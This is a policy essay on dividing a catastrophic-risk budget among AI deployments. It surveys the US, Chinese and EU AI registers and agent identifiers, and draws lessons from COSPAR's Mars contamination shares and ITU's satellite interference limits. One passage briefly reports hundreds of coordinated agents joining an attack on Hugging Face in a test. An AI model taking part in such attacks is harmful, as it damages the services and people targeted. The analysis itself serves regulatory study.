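These inputs are invented, and 1,000 settings is low, since the civilian agencies of the US government alone reported more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025. Systems that combine two models would add another 9.5 million combinations, because twenty models form 190 pairs.

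Nobody could assess a million combinations one by one, but many of them can share an entry. Two combinations can share one if a single estimate of risk is high enough to cover both. A regulator could use this rule to shorten the list in three steps:

1. A model that could not cause a catastrophe even with the best available scaffold needs only one entry. If 16 of the 20 models are like this, 800,000 combinations become 16 entries.
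2. Scaffolds that give a model the same powers can share an entry. The relevant powers include running code, reaching the internet, using passwords and starting other agents. Perhaps the 50 scaffolds form five groups.
3. Settings can share an entry if an agent could reach similar systems in them and similar people give it instructions. Perhaps the 1,000 settings form ten groups.

The four remaining models would then need $4 \times 5 \times 10 = 200$ entries, for a total of 216. The list is manageable, but grouping does not reduce the risk. Each of the 200 entries stands for 1,000 combinations on average, so its share of the risk budget has to cover their combined risk.

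The first step removes the most entries but is the least reliable, because the best available scaffold may improve after the test. Sol's score tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, with no new training. Testing each model with several scaffolds, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends, would catch some such improvements, but the regulator would still need a safety margin and a rule for retesting.

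A model can also add to its own scaffold. ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. A regulator who listed scaffolds by the tools operators supply would have missed those programs.

### The US inventory of federal AI uses

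Governments already keep lists of deployed AI systems, but no government designed its list to prevent catastrophes. The United States requires federal agencies to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that collects the inventories, defines a use as a specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or applies AI for its mission. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most basic and applied research.

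OMB also calls it "impracticable" to list every use of ordinary commercial software. An agency may instead certify once that it uses AI for any of 20 common purposes. Most of these are harmless, such as booking travel, but they include generating code and managing the security controls of information systems. An agent that writes code on an agency's servers could fall under either of those two purposes. The agency would then have to list it separately only if it counted as high-impact, a label for uses that need extra risk management.

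The 2025 US federal inventory of AI use cases has 3,611 entries. Sources disagree on how much it has grown since 2024. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105 percent rise from 1,757 entries. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a 69 percent rise, which implies about 2,130 entries in 2024. Some agencies do not give their entries permanent identifiers, so analysts cannot reliably match one year's list to the next. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of the uses. Most of the rest were still in development or already retired.

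Some of the growth came from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). NASA had started to include research projects that it previously left out.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, has repeatedly found gaps in federal agencies' AI inventories. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that 15 of 20 agencies had incomplete or inaccurate inventories, and that two had listed things they later decided were not AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March audit of the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service, found that the agency's list had grown from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. At least 43 of the uses added later had already begun by August 2022, so the first list missed more uses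 than it included. One system for spotting possible insider threats took more than two and a half years to appear on the list.

In 2025, the IRS list still left out software that criminal investigators used to gather evidence online. It had also omitted the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, because officials did not know its service involved AI. An IRS procurement official said the agency had not examined thousands of contracting documents for AI.

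GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what counts as one use. The IRS had one entry for a tool that chose tax returns for research audits, although two other units now used it to choose returns for enforcement. Another entry covered a code translator and a chatbot that worked independently of it. GAO would have split these two entries into five. IRS officials answered that a use is a scenario and may involve several models. The IRS had a written definition and a dedicated inventory team, but it still could not agree with its auditor on whether it had two sources or five.

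OMB's guidance sets no penalty for agencies that fail to report. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, and published its first in March 2026. A second audit that year, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that officials could not explain the missing inventories. GAO recommended that the agency write reporting procedures, and the agency agreed.

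By April 2026 agencies had to bring high-impact uses up to minimum risk-management standards or stop using them, unless a senior official granted a waiver. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around the deadline and that some removed the high-impact label. Agencies had also decided that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not. Some of those decisions may be correct, but a regulator who let operators choose their own risk group would similarly tempt them to understate their risk. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

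### China's filing register

China's register covers much more than a list of government uses because companies must file any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, handles full filings. Its local offices register applications that only call an already filed model.

By the end of October 2026 the two lists had 1,245 services and 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Ten months earlier they had 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The list of applications is growing faster than the list of services, and its growth is accelerating. It gained 68 entries in May and June, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026),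 then 133 in July and August and 224 in September and October.

An application that is already online must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number. This is useful for apportionment because it ties a deployment to a model the regulator knows. If the regulator found a dangerous flaw in a filed model, it could look up the registered applications that use that model. The American inventory has a field for the vendor's name but no separate field for the model.

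According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, the regulator may take down unfiled public services in enforcement sweeps, particularly if they have many users or generate illegal content. App stores must also check that a service has complied before listing it, so providers who don't file lose an important route to customers.

The entries are services, not models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. One company can file several services, and one entry can cover a very large number of users. The register now includes AI agents that run on phones, among them Xiaomi's "miclaw", according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026). Xiaomi's agent counts as one entry regardless of how many phones run it.

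The filing duty also reflects the regulator's concern with public opinion. The provider of a chatbot that discusses the news has to file, while a company that uses an agent only inside its own network, even to manage a chemical plant, falls outside the rules, which target public services. The company's agent is the more important of the two to list in a budget for catastrophic risk.

### The EU database and independent indexes

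The EU chose its categories by risk. Under the AI Act, companies that sell high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring or public benefits, must enter them in a European database before putting them on the market. Public authorities must also register their own use of such systems. A provider that fails to register can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

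The database will have gaps even if everyone complies. Private companies that only use a high-risk system generally do not have to register, so a system that one company sells to 500 banks is one entry. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead, and policing and border control systems go into a non-public section of the database. General-purpose agents are not automatically classed as high-risk, so many deployments that worry AI safety researchers would not need to be registered.

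The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. An amending law postponed them to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The database is therefore unlikely to be nearly complete before 2028.

Researchers have also compiled lists of agents. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 agentic systems, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30. The second list is shorter because the team chose to document fewer, prominent products in more detail, not because the number of agents had halved. Both teams relied mostly on public information and could not make developers report, so a developer who ignored their questions risked only a blank field. The indexes are good evidence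 of how much developers disclose, but they were not meant to count agents.

### Identifiers for agents

Agents can also be labeled while they run. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposes agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. An identifier would show a website or another agent that it is dealing with an AI system, and which one. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt et al., 2024) proposes attaching the identifier to an instance, such as one chat session, and linking it to information about the underlying system. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) describes a way to build this on existing web logins. An agent would carry credentials that show which agent it is, which person it acts for and what that person has allowed it to do.

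If operators used such identifiers widely, a regulator could count how many agents an operator runs at once and how many use a particular model, which nobody can do now. It could also see which agents were involved in an incident. Linking each identifier to a registered deployment, as China's display rule links applications to models, would show how much activity each entry on the list represents.

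The identifiers would cover only operators who cooperate. A company that runs a model on its own servers can label every session, but somebody who runs an open-weight model at home can leave the label off, and an agent that controls an ordinary web browser can pass for a person. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers, but they would first have to recognise them as agents. Identifiers that name the person behind an agent also make that person easier to track across websites, which gives even honest users a reason to leave them off.

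Short-lived agents are harder to count, even when the operator cooperates fully. Suppose a company keeps 500 agents running day and night, and each one shuts down after finishing a ten-minute task. The company starts 72,000 agents a day and about 26 million a year, but never has more than 500 at once, and all of them belong to one deployment. If it gave each agent one minute of work instead of ten, the yearly count would rise to about 260 million for the same amount of work.

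The number of sources to count depends on how the agents could cause harm. If they all run the same model and share its flaws, counting them as 26 million separate sources would make each one's share of the risk budget unreasonably small. Counting them as one deployment gives a reasonable share, but it hides the difference between a company that runs five agents and one that runs 500. In OpenAI's July test, hundreds of agents under one operator joined the attack on Hugging Face. Cooperating agents can do things that none of them could do alone, so multiplying the risk estimate for one agent by the number of agents could underestimate the total risk.

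Agent-hours are a steadier measure than the number of agents. A company that keeps 500 agents running at all times uses 12,000 agent-hours a day, whether each agent lasts one minute or ten. Aviation regulators similarly count flight hours instead of flights. A register could therefore keep one entry per deployment and require the operator to report agent-hours and the largest number of agents that can work together. Identifiers would let the regulator check those reports against logs, but only for deployments already on the register.

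## Two limits that were divided by an assumed number of sources

Concorde's certifiers could assume a hundred failure conditions because a finished design can fail in a limited number of ways. A regulator who divides a risk budget among AI systems would have to assume a number that includes systems nobody has built yet. Two international bodies have done this in other fields. In the 1960s the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), a body of space scientists, capped the total chance of contaminating Mars over all the missions it expected. In 2000 the members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, capped the total radio interference from a new type of satellite system and divided that total by 3.5.

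### Sixty landings on Mars

Biologists feared that microbes from Earth could reach Mars on a spacecraft, multiply there and ruin the search for native life. In 1959 NASA ordered that payloads be sterilised if they might hit another world. *When Biospheres Collide* (Meltzer, 2011) recounts that the agency found it could not kill every microbe without damaging the equipment, and settled for making contamination unlikely.

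In 1964, COSPAR set numerical limits for "unlikely". A spacecraft meant to land could have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying a living organism, and an unsterilised flyby or orbiter at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of hitting the planet by accident.

These limits came from a model by the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman. They did not expect every mission to find life, so scientists would need many missions to learn whether Mars had any, and the planet had to stay uncontaminated until the last one was done. The acceptable risk per mission therefore depended on the number of missions. The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) gives their figures as 60 landers, 30 flybys and orbiters, and 1,200 biological experiments.

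Levinthal, Lederberg and Sagan later wrote in *Relationship of Planetary Quarantine to Biological Search Strategy* (1968) that the standard rested on the premises that finding and describing life mattered more than anything else and that this might take as many as 60 missions. They also recognised that the number would change, because each completed mission changes what scientists know, and so how many more missions they need and how much risk each can take. They recommended starting with flybys and orbiters, and landing only spacecraft that had been sterilised by heat as the last step before launch.

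A limit for each spacecraft does not cap the total risk. Sixty landers at the 1964 limit would together have had up to a 0.6 percent chance of delivering a living organism. In 1966 a COSPAR subcommittee recommended a total limit of $10^{-3}$, or 0.1 percent, on the probability that a planet would be contaminated during the "period of biological exploration", and COSPAR formally adopted it in 1969. The period was the time scientists would need to finish looking for life, which COSPAR put at 20 years, from 1968 to 1988. Another study from 1967 expected 64 flights to Mars by 2000. Equal shares of the total would have been about 1 in 90,000 for each of Sagan and Coleman's 90 spacecraft and 1 in 64,000 for each of the 64 flights.

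### Shares for nations and for missions

COSPAR did not hand out equal shares. It first divided the total among countries, as Meltzer's history shows:

| Holder | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| United States | $4.4 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Soviet Union | $4.4 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| All other countries together | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Total | $10^{-3}$ |

No other country had yet sent a spacecraft to a planet, so the third row was a residual share for newcomers, equal to 12 percent of the budget.

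NASA's planetary quarantine officer then divided the American share among missions, considering the type of mission and how many similar ones NASA expected to fly. *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models* (Harrison and North, 1973) describes the plans behind these shares as tentative. A contractor, Exotech Systems, kept a running account of the chance that past missions had contaminated a planet and of the shares planned for future ones.

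The two Viking missions, which landed on Mars in 1976, at first received $7.2 \times 10^{-5}$ each. The American share would have covered only six missions of that size, so NASA cannot have been planning for close to 60 landers of its own. After several Mariner spacecraft had successfully flown to Mars, the officer raised the two Vikings' combined share from $1.44 \times 10^{-4}$ to $2 \times 10^{-4}$, which left a little over half of the American share for everything else.

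Whether such an increase keeps the total risk within the limit depends on why there was budget to spare. If analysts had overestimated Mariner's risk before launch, they could correct the account and give the difference to Viking. But if the officer returned a share because the spacecraft had missed Mars as planned, the limit would no longer cover the whole period. Suppose every mission has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating Mars, and its share goes to the next mission once it has flown safely. No more than 1 in 10,000 would ever be in use, but the chances over 60 missions would add up to 0.6 percent, six times the budget.

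### From a share to a clean spacecraft

A mission team had to turn its share into a standard of cleanliness. It used a formula from Sagan and Coleman:

$$P_c \approx m \times P_g$$

Here $P_c$ is the chance that the mission contaminates the planet, $m$ is the average number of living organisms it releases there, and $P_g$ is the chance that a given organism survives, multiplies and spreads. To estimate $m$, engineers multiplied the number of microbes on board at launch by the chances of a microbe surviving the vacuum, the ultraviolet light and atmospheric entry, and of escaping from the spacecraft on the ground.

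Even the starting number of microbes in a landing capsule was uncertain, with estimates ranging from 100,000 to 1 billion depending on how many were sealed inside materials and between joined surfaces. According to Meltzer, this range changed the time needed for sterilisation by more than 20 hours. Long heating could also damage the spacecraft. A Viking manager recalled that NASA could buy little or nothing off the shelf that would meet the requirements.

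Harrison and North, of the Stanford Research Institute, objected that the formula treats organisms as independent. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that Mars is hospitable to every microbe from Earth, and that otherwise it kills them all. If a lander releases 1,000 organisms, the formula gives a 10 percent chance of contamination, but the true chance is 1 in 10,000, because the organisms all live or all die. Adding up the chances overstates the risk in the same way for copies of an AI model that share a flaw.

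They also pointed out that the formula can give too low a risk because the number of organisms released and each one's chance of growing are related. A lander that crashes off course may release many more organisms, and may do so near the poles, where scientists thought liquid water was most likely. Suppose that 1 landing in 100 is a crash that releases 1,000 organisms, each with a 1 in a million chance of growing. The other 99 release one organism each, with a 1 in 10 billion chance of growing. Multiplying the averages gives a risk of about 1 in 9 million per landing. The true risk is about 1 in 100,000, roughly 90 times higher.

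### The supposed tenfold cut of 1978

The Viking landers found no organic matter in the soil, and their experiments suggested there was a strong oxidant at the surface. There was also no liquid water. In 1978 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, used these results to re-estimate $P_g$. It recommended values below $10^{-10}$ for the top six centimetres of soil away from the poles, below $10^{-8}$ for deeper soil there and below $10^{-7}$ for the polar caps.

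Some accounts say that the total itself changed in 1978. Sterns (1999), in *The Scientific/Legal Implications of Planetary Protection and Exobiology*, writes that the total probability of contamination fell by an order of magnitude because of the new values for growth. The technical histories contradict this. According to the National Research Council, the 1978 report kept the limit at $10^{-3}$ for each planet, and NASA's policy still had that figure in 1981.

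The confusion may come from the move from $10^{-4}$ in 1964 to $10^{-3}$ a few years later. The first number limits the chance that a single lander carries a living organism, while the second limits the chance that all missions together contaminate a planet.

The actual 1978 revision was far larger than tenfold relative to early estimates. In the early 1960s, L. D. Jaffe of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) put the chance of microbes growing on Mars at close to 1. The National Research Council cites a finding that estimates of $P_g$ varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978.

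This uncertainty is easy to compare with the uncertainty about the number of missions. Suppose a lander has a share of 1 in 10,000, half the two Vikings' combined share after the increase. Under the formula, the average number of living organisms it may release is its share divided by $P_g$. If planners expected twice as many missions, they would halve the share.

| Chance that one organism grows | Organisms the lander may release, on average | The same, if planners expect twice as many missions |
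|---|---|---|
| About 1 (Jaffe) | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| 1 in 10,000 (Harrison and North's illustration) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10 billion (1978 ceiling for surface soil) | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |

Doubling the number of missions halves the allowance, but replacing Jaffe's estimate with the committee's multiplies the allowance by 10 billion. No plausible error in the number of missions would change it nearly as much. Even a plan for 60 landers that ended with one would be wrong by a factor of only 60.

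The bottom row also suggests that a Viking lander might not have needed sterilising to stay within its share. The pre-sterilisation standard allowed 300,000 bacterial spores on board, fewer than the million organisms in the table. But spore counts are a poor measure of the total life on a spacecraft, because laboratory cultures can miss up to 99 percent of microbes.

### Why COSPAR gave up the total

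The 1978 committee recommended its numbers "reluctantly", because NASA could not apply the existing policy without a value for $P_g$. It also wrote, "The assignment of numerical probabilities to phenomena that are qualitatively unknown is inappropriate."

NASA had JPL draft a replacement. In *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection*, Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues (1981) found two weaknesses in the existing approach. The inputs were uncertain, above all $P_g$, and each mission's share depended on a forecast of how many missions would follow. The paper called the assignment of $P_g$ the most serious objection.

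They kept the forecast in a smaller role, though it had plainly failed. They thought that a policy should in principle not depend on any list of planned missions, but that in practice it had to fit existing plans. NASA had written the policy with Mars in mind, but had since postponed further exploration of Mars until the 1990s. The missions planned before then were going to places such as Jupiter, Saturn and Venus, where there was little to protect. After the Vikings, no spacecraft landed on Mars until 1997.

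When another committee reviewed the change in 1992, the number of missions was no longer part of the argument. The National Academies' *Assessment of the 1978 Report* attributes the failure of the probabilistic approach entirely to gaps in knowledge about microbes and Mars. The committee ran the formula with reasonable inputs and found that a lander could carry nearly 100 billion microbes and still meet the $10^{-3}$ limit. It concluded that multiplying so many uncertain probabilities was very unlikely to give a meaningful answer.

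The evidence therefore points to unknown biology as the main cause of the change, with the unknown number of missions mattering much less. All of these reviewers worked for or advised NASA, and Barengoltz and colleagues openly wanted to relieve flight projects of unnecessary burdens, so the reviewers may have stressed whichever weakness was easiest to demonstrate. But the calculation in the table supports the same conclusion. NASA could also manage the unknown number of missions by revising the shares between launches, though this would not have shown whether a microbe could grow on Mars.

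In 1984 COSPAR replaced the shares with five categories based on the target and the type of mission. A mission to a body of no biological interest has no requirements. A flyby of Jupiter needs only documentation, while a Mars orbiter may need a clean room and a flight path that avoids accidental impact. Mars landers must meet limits on the number of microbes they carry, and missions that bring samples back to Earth have the strictest rules.

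The categories removed the need to forecast the number of missions, but they also removed the cap on total risk. Ten landers that all meet the same standard pose up to ten times the risk of one, and the categories don't limit the number of landers. Some probability limits remain, such as the one on the chance that an orbiter crashes, but each covers 20 or 50 years from a mission's launch, so the period starts again with every new mission.

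The estimate of $P_g$ is also still implicit, though mission teams no longer have to write it down. As the National Research Council points out, choosing a fixed standard of cleanliness to keep the risk below some level implies a belief about how likely microbes are to grow.

### Three and a half satellite systems

The physics of ITU's problem was much better understood. A geostationary satellite circles the Earth once a day above the equator, so it seems to stay still in the sky and a fixed dish can point at it. Satellites in non-geostationary systems, such as SpaceX's Starlink, move across the sky. Some use the same frequencies as geostationary satellites, and one that passes through a dish's line of sight can drown out the signal the dish is meant to receive.

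The limits are on equivalent power flux density (EPFD), the sum of the power that reaches a dish from all the satellites in a system, with more weight given to those near the direction the dish points. ITU members set provisional EPFD limits in 1997 and revised them in 2000.

Transfinite's *Resolution 770 After WRC-23*, a technical note from a maker of software for checking the limits, explains how they worked out the total:

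1. Experts collected a set of reference links, each a model of a real connection between a geostationary satellite and the ground, with its losses from rain.
2. The non-geostationary operators proposed limits on the interference from all their systems together.
3. The experts calculated how much of each link's lost service this interference would cause and compared the result with a 3 percent limit.
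4. They kept total limits that passed for every reference link and were acceptable to all parties.
5. They converted these into limits for a single system, using the factor 3.5.

The total limit is a set of levels, each of which interference may exceed only for a certain fraction of the time. For a 60-centimetre dish in one group of frequency bands, interference from all non-geostationary systems together must stay at or below −168.6 decibels for 90 percent of the time and must never exceed −160. These decibels are relative to one watt per square metre in 40 kilohertz of spectrum. Dividing a power by 3.5 lowers it by about 5.4 decibels, so one system's equal share of the −168.6 level would be about −174.

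ITU's *Resolution 76 (Rev.WRC-23)* (2023) describes the 3.5 as the assumed "maximum effective number" of systems. The number can be fractional because two systems that each cause half of the interference permitted for one system count as one effective system. If seven systems all caused the full permitted amount at the same place, frequency and time, they would produce twice the total limit.

ITU members had reason to expect few systems, because non-geostationary systems that share a frequency also interfere with one another, and their operators must coordinate and take steps to avoid it. The resolution states that, because of these measures, the number of systems is likely to "remain small" and their total interference is likely to be small too. It adds that the total could still exceed the limits in some instances.

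This reasoning is better than a guess, but it relies on how well satellites can avoid each other, which has improved since 2000. Better avoidance lets more systems share a band but also reduces the interference from each, so total interference could rise or fall.

### Checking the total

ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau checks each system before it operates. A government files a description of the system, and the Bureau calculates the EPFD it would produce and gives a favourable finding if the result is within the single-system limit. Transfinite writes that the Bureau has used this process successfully since 2000. But the process checks each system only against one share of the total and doesn't add the systems' EPFD together.

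A government can also split one system into several filings, and different governments may submit them. The resolution notes that some systems use several filings and warns against misapplying the single-system limits. If each filing received a full share, an operator with three filings could cause most of the interference that members allowed for 3.5 systems.

The resolution does not say how many systems countries have filed or are operating, and a search found no reliable count. Counting filings would overstate the number of systems because of the splitting, and perhaps because operators do not build everything they file. Even an exact count of systems in operation would not show whether the world has passed 3.5 effective ones because, as ITU members noted, systems' orbits differ so much that total interference will not be directly related to the number of systems.

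The resolution therefore requires the governments responsible for the systems to calculate the total interference jointly at regular consultation meetings, for example once a year. They must count all satellites in operation and, if needed, those due for launch before the next meeting. If the total is over the limit, they must reduce it quickly, unless the governments whose geostationary satellites are affected accept a higher level. The responsible governments must also share the allowance fairly among the systems, but the resolution has no formula for a fair share.

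The full meetings have not begun, because governments may meet only to organise the process until ITU adopts a suitable method of calculation. An older recommendation describes ways to add up interference from several systems, but ITU wants a method that accurately models how the satellites operate. The resolution calls for this method urgently, preferably before 30 July 2027, along with a method for adjusting systems that together exceed the total. By that date, the limits on single systems will have been in use for 27 years without an agreed way to check whether the assumed figure of 3.5 still gives adequate protection.

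The rules also have no step at which the Bureau refuses a new system because the total is used up. ITU members expected interference among the systems to limit their number, and they provided for governments to cut back afterwards if it did not.

### The reviews of 2025 and 2026

The United States has meanwhile dropped the EPFD limits from its own rules. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the country's satellite services, opened a review in 2025 and unanimously adopted new rules on 30 April 2026. According to DLA Piper's *FCC modernizes satellite spectrum-sharing rules* (2026), the new rules test whether a non-geostationary system makes a geostationary service worse, instead of limiting how much power can arrive. The test applies in three bands between 10.7 and 20.2 gigahertz, and operators must also coordinate with one another in good faith.

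The FCC's *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026) is the official notice of the change. In the order, FCC (2026) officials called the old limits "an enormous regulatory constraint" and argued that modern satellites can share frequencies much better. For example, when interference rises, a modern link can adjust its signal and continue at a lower speed, where an older one might have failed. Their argument is that the limits were too strict for each system, and it does not depend on whether 3.5 was the right number of systems.

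ITU had moved in a similar direction in 2019 for higher frequencies, between 37.5 and 51.4 gigahertz. Its members decided against new EPFD limits there because the curves can favour one operator's design over another's. They instead allowed each system to increase a reference link's permitted outage time by 3 percent and to reduce its average efficiency by up to 3 percent.

Limits of this type are closer to the harm, but they still apply to one system at a time. Ten systems that each reduced a link's efficiency by the full 3 percent allowed could together reduce it by more than a quarter, so a separate rule would have to cap the total.

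The ITU limits still apply in other countries, and only a world conference can change them. ITU's working party on satellite services is studying the matter before the next conference, in 2027. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reports that one meeting of the working party had separate groups for the EPFD limits and for the resolution on the total.

### Known owners and unknown numbers

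COSPAR and ITU both knew who was responsible for each source. Nobody could send a spacecraft to Mars in secret, and a government has to file every satellite system for which it wants international protection. Either body could have kept an accurate register of what existed at the time, but it would not have shown how many missions or systems would come in the next twenty years, which was the number they had to divide by.

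The Mars estimate turned out to be far too high for the planned period. The error was safe but expensive, because it called for smaller shares and cleaner spacecraft than the actual number of missions required. The satellite estimate would be too low if more than 3.5 effective systems came into use, and the systems together could then cause too much interference even if each complied with its own limit. Nobody has shown that this has happened.

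COSPAR abandoned its total mostly because $P_g$, the chance that a microbe grows on Mars, was hard to estimate. The FCC changed its rules because it considered the limit on each system outdated. The number of sources was not the main reason for either reform. A regulator who got the number of AI systems right could have trouble similar to COSPAR's, because the chance that one model causes a catastrophe is at least as hard to estimate as $P_g$.

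COSPAR's number was easier to correct than ITU's. Two countries held 88 percent of the budget, missions were years apart, and one NASA official could change the American shares before the next launch. ITU would need many governments to agree on cuts for operators that already have satellites in orbit and favourable findings for their filings. The resolution guarantees that changes to a system made under this process will not affect its regulatory status.

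Interference, however, stops when operators reduce their power, so ITU can still fix the problem if it learns late that it assumed too few systems. Microbes that had spread across Mars would have stayed there, so COSPAR had to choose its number of sources before the early landings and make it high enough to be safe. Anyone who sets a budget for AI catastrophes is in the same position.

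## What growth in the number of sources does to the shares

Suppose that in April 2025 a regulator had set a risk budget of $B$ per year for frontier models and split it equally among the 30 or so public models above $10^{25}$ FLOP. Each model would have had a share of $B/30$. On the median forecast of Kumar and Manning, there will be 165 such models by the end of 2028. The regulator could then keep either the old shares or the old total:

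$$165 \times \frac{B}{30} = 5.5B \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{B}{165} = \frac{1}{5.5} \times \frac{B}{30}$$

If the shares stay the same as the number of sources grows, the public bears more risk. With a budget of 1 in 1,000 per year, the permitted risk rises to 5.5 in 1,000, even though every developer complies and nobody decided to accept more risk.

If the total stays the same, developers bear the burden, because each model's limit falls from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 165,000. A developer that designed its safeguards for the old limit has to improve them or withdraw the model, and one that has published the weights can do neither.

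The forecast's 90 percent range is 103 to 306 models, which puts the factor between 3.4 and 10. The forecast leaves out models that companies modify or wrap in their own scaffolding, and Kumar and Manning note that regulation could apply to those too.

The figure of $5.5B$ is an upper bound, and the actual risk may grow more slowly. If ten criminal groups each attempt one attack a year with the best model they can get, a second equally good model doesn't add an eleventh group. The groups would spread over more models, and each model's risk would fall. Accident risk does grow with each additional developer that tests dangerous abilities, because each can lose control of its own test. A regulator who wanted to rely on attacks being spread over more models would need evidence that this effect outweighs the added accident risk.

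### Correcting the estimate as sources arrive

A regulator who doesn't know the final number of sources can start with an estimate and revise it. Trauth (1967) worked out how to do this for Mars missions in *A Sequential Decision Model of Planetary Quarantine Primary Objectives*, a Sandia Laboratory report written for NASA while COSPAR was settling its total limit. He assumed that nobody knew how many missions would fly or how long the search for life would last. But officials were willing to estimate the number of missions over the next 20 years, and his method needs only an estimate that planners can replace later.

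Let $Q$ be the required probability that the planet stays uncontaminated, which is 0.999 in his examples. Planners first expect $N_1$ missions and give each the same limit $P_1$ on its chance of contaminating the planet:

$$(1-P_1)^{N_1} = Q$$

With ten missions, $P_1$ is about $10^{-4}$. After $M_1$ of them have flown, the planners realise that they need $N_2$ more missions instead of the $N_1 - M_1$ still on the schedule. The missions that have flown keep their old limit, and the new limit $P_2$ has to satisfy

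$$(1-P_1)^{M_1}(1-P_2)^{N_2} = Q.$$

Everything in this equation except $P_2$ is known. For small probabilities the solution is very close to

$$P_2 \approx P_1 \times \frac{N_1 - M_1}{N_2},$$

which is the unspent risk divided by the number of missions still to come. The planners can repeat the step whenever their estimate changes. In one of Trauth's examples, they twice find that they need ten more missions when only five remain on the schedule:

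| Estimate | Missions still to come | Missions flown under this limit | Limit for each | Risk used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | $10^{-4}$ | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Second | 10 | 5 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Third | 10 | 10 | $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Total | | 20 | | $10^{-3}$ |

If the planners had known from the start that 20 missions would fly, they could have given each a limit of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. Because their first estimate was wrong, five missions got twice that limit and the last ten got half of it. The limits still added up to $10^{-3}$.

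Trauth advised planners to re-estimate as soon as they see that the number of missions will grow. Suppose 15 missions will fly instead of ten. If the planners notice after five launches, each of the remaining ten missions can have $5 \times 10^{-5}$. If they notice after eight, each of the remaining seven can have about $2.9 \times 10^{-5}$. If they notice only after all ten have flown, no budget is left for the last five.

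He suggested that a limit might remain attainable until it had tightened by a factor of ten. If each revision halves the limit, planners can work through four estimates before passing that point. The AI forecast would reach it in a single correction. If a regulator planned for 30 models and learned after 15 arrivals that there would be 165, the other 150 would have to share the remaining half of the budget. Each would get $B/300$, a tenth of the original $B/30$.

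Trauth saw several ways to soften the tightening. One was to replace a past mission's limit with a later estimate of its actual risk, if measurements after launch showed that the mission had done better than required. If the first five missions turned out to have had a risk of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ each, half their limit, the next ten could have $7.5 \times 10^{-5}$ each instead of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. As with the Mariner shares, a safe flight alone would not raise the later limits.

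He also thought planners could occasionally lower $Q$ very slightly. To let all 15 missions keep the original limit of $10^{-4}$, they would lower $Q$ from 0.999 to about 0.9985. This small drop in the probability of success raises the permitted chance of contamination by half, from 0.001 to about 0.0015.

When a new estimate is lower than the old one, planners may relax the limit or keep it as a margin against later increases. Trauth saw a case for keeping the limit if missions could still meet it.

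One of the rival models Trauth reviewed counted "sources of contamination" instead of missions. He objected that somebody would have to list every source and decide how much each mattered. He also expected the sources to change more over time than the classes of spacecraft. Both objections apply to a regulator who tries to budget for derivatives and scaffolds as well as frontier models.

### Holding back a part for newcomers

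COSPAR reserved 12 percent of its Mars risk budget for countries that had not yet sent a spacecraft to a planet. A regulator could likewise reserve a share for future models, so that they could be added without cutting the shares of existing ones.

Setting the size of this residual share requires a forecast of how many models will arrive. If a regulator kept 12 percent of an AI budget for later models, the first 30 models would each get $0.029B. If 135 more arrived, each of those would get $0.0009B, about 1/33 as much. To give all 165 equal shares, the regulator would have to hold back 82 percent of the budget at the start, when there were only 30 models.

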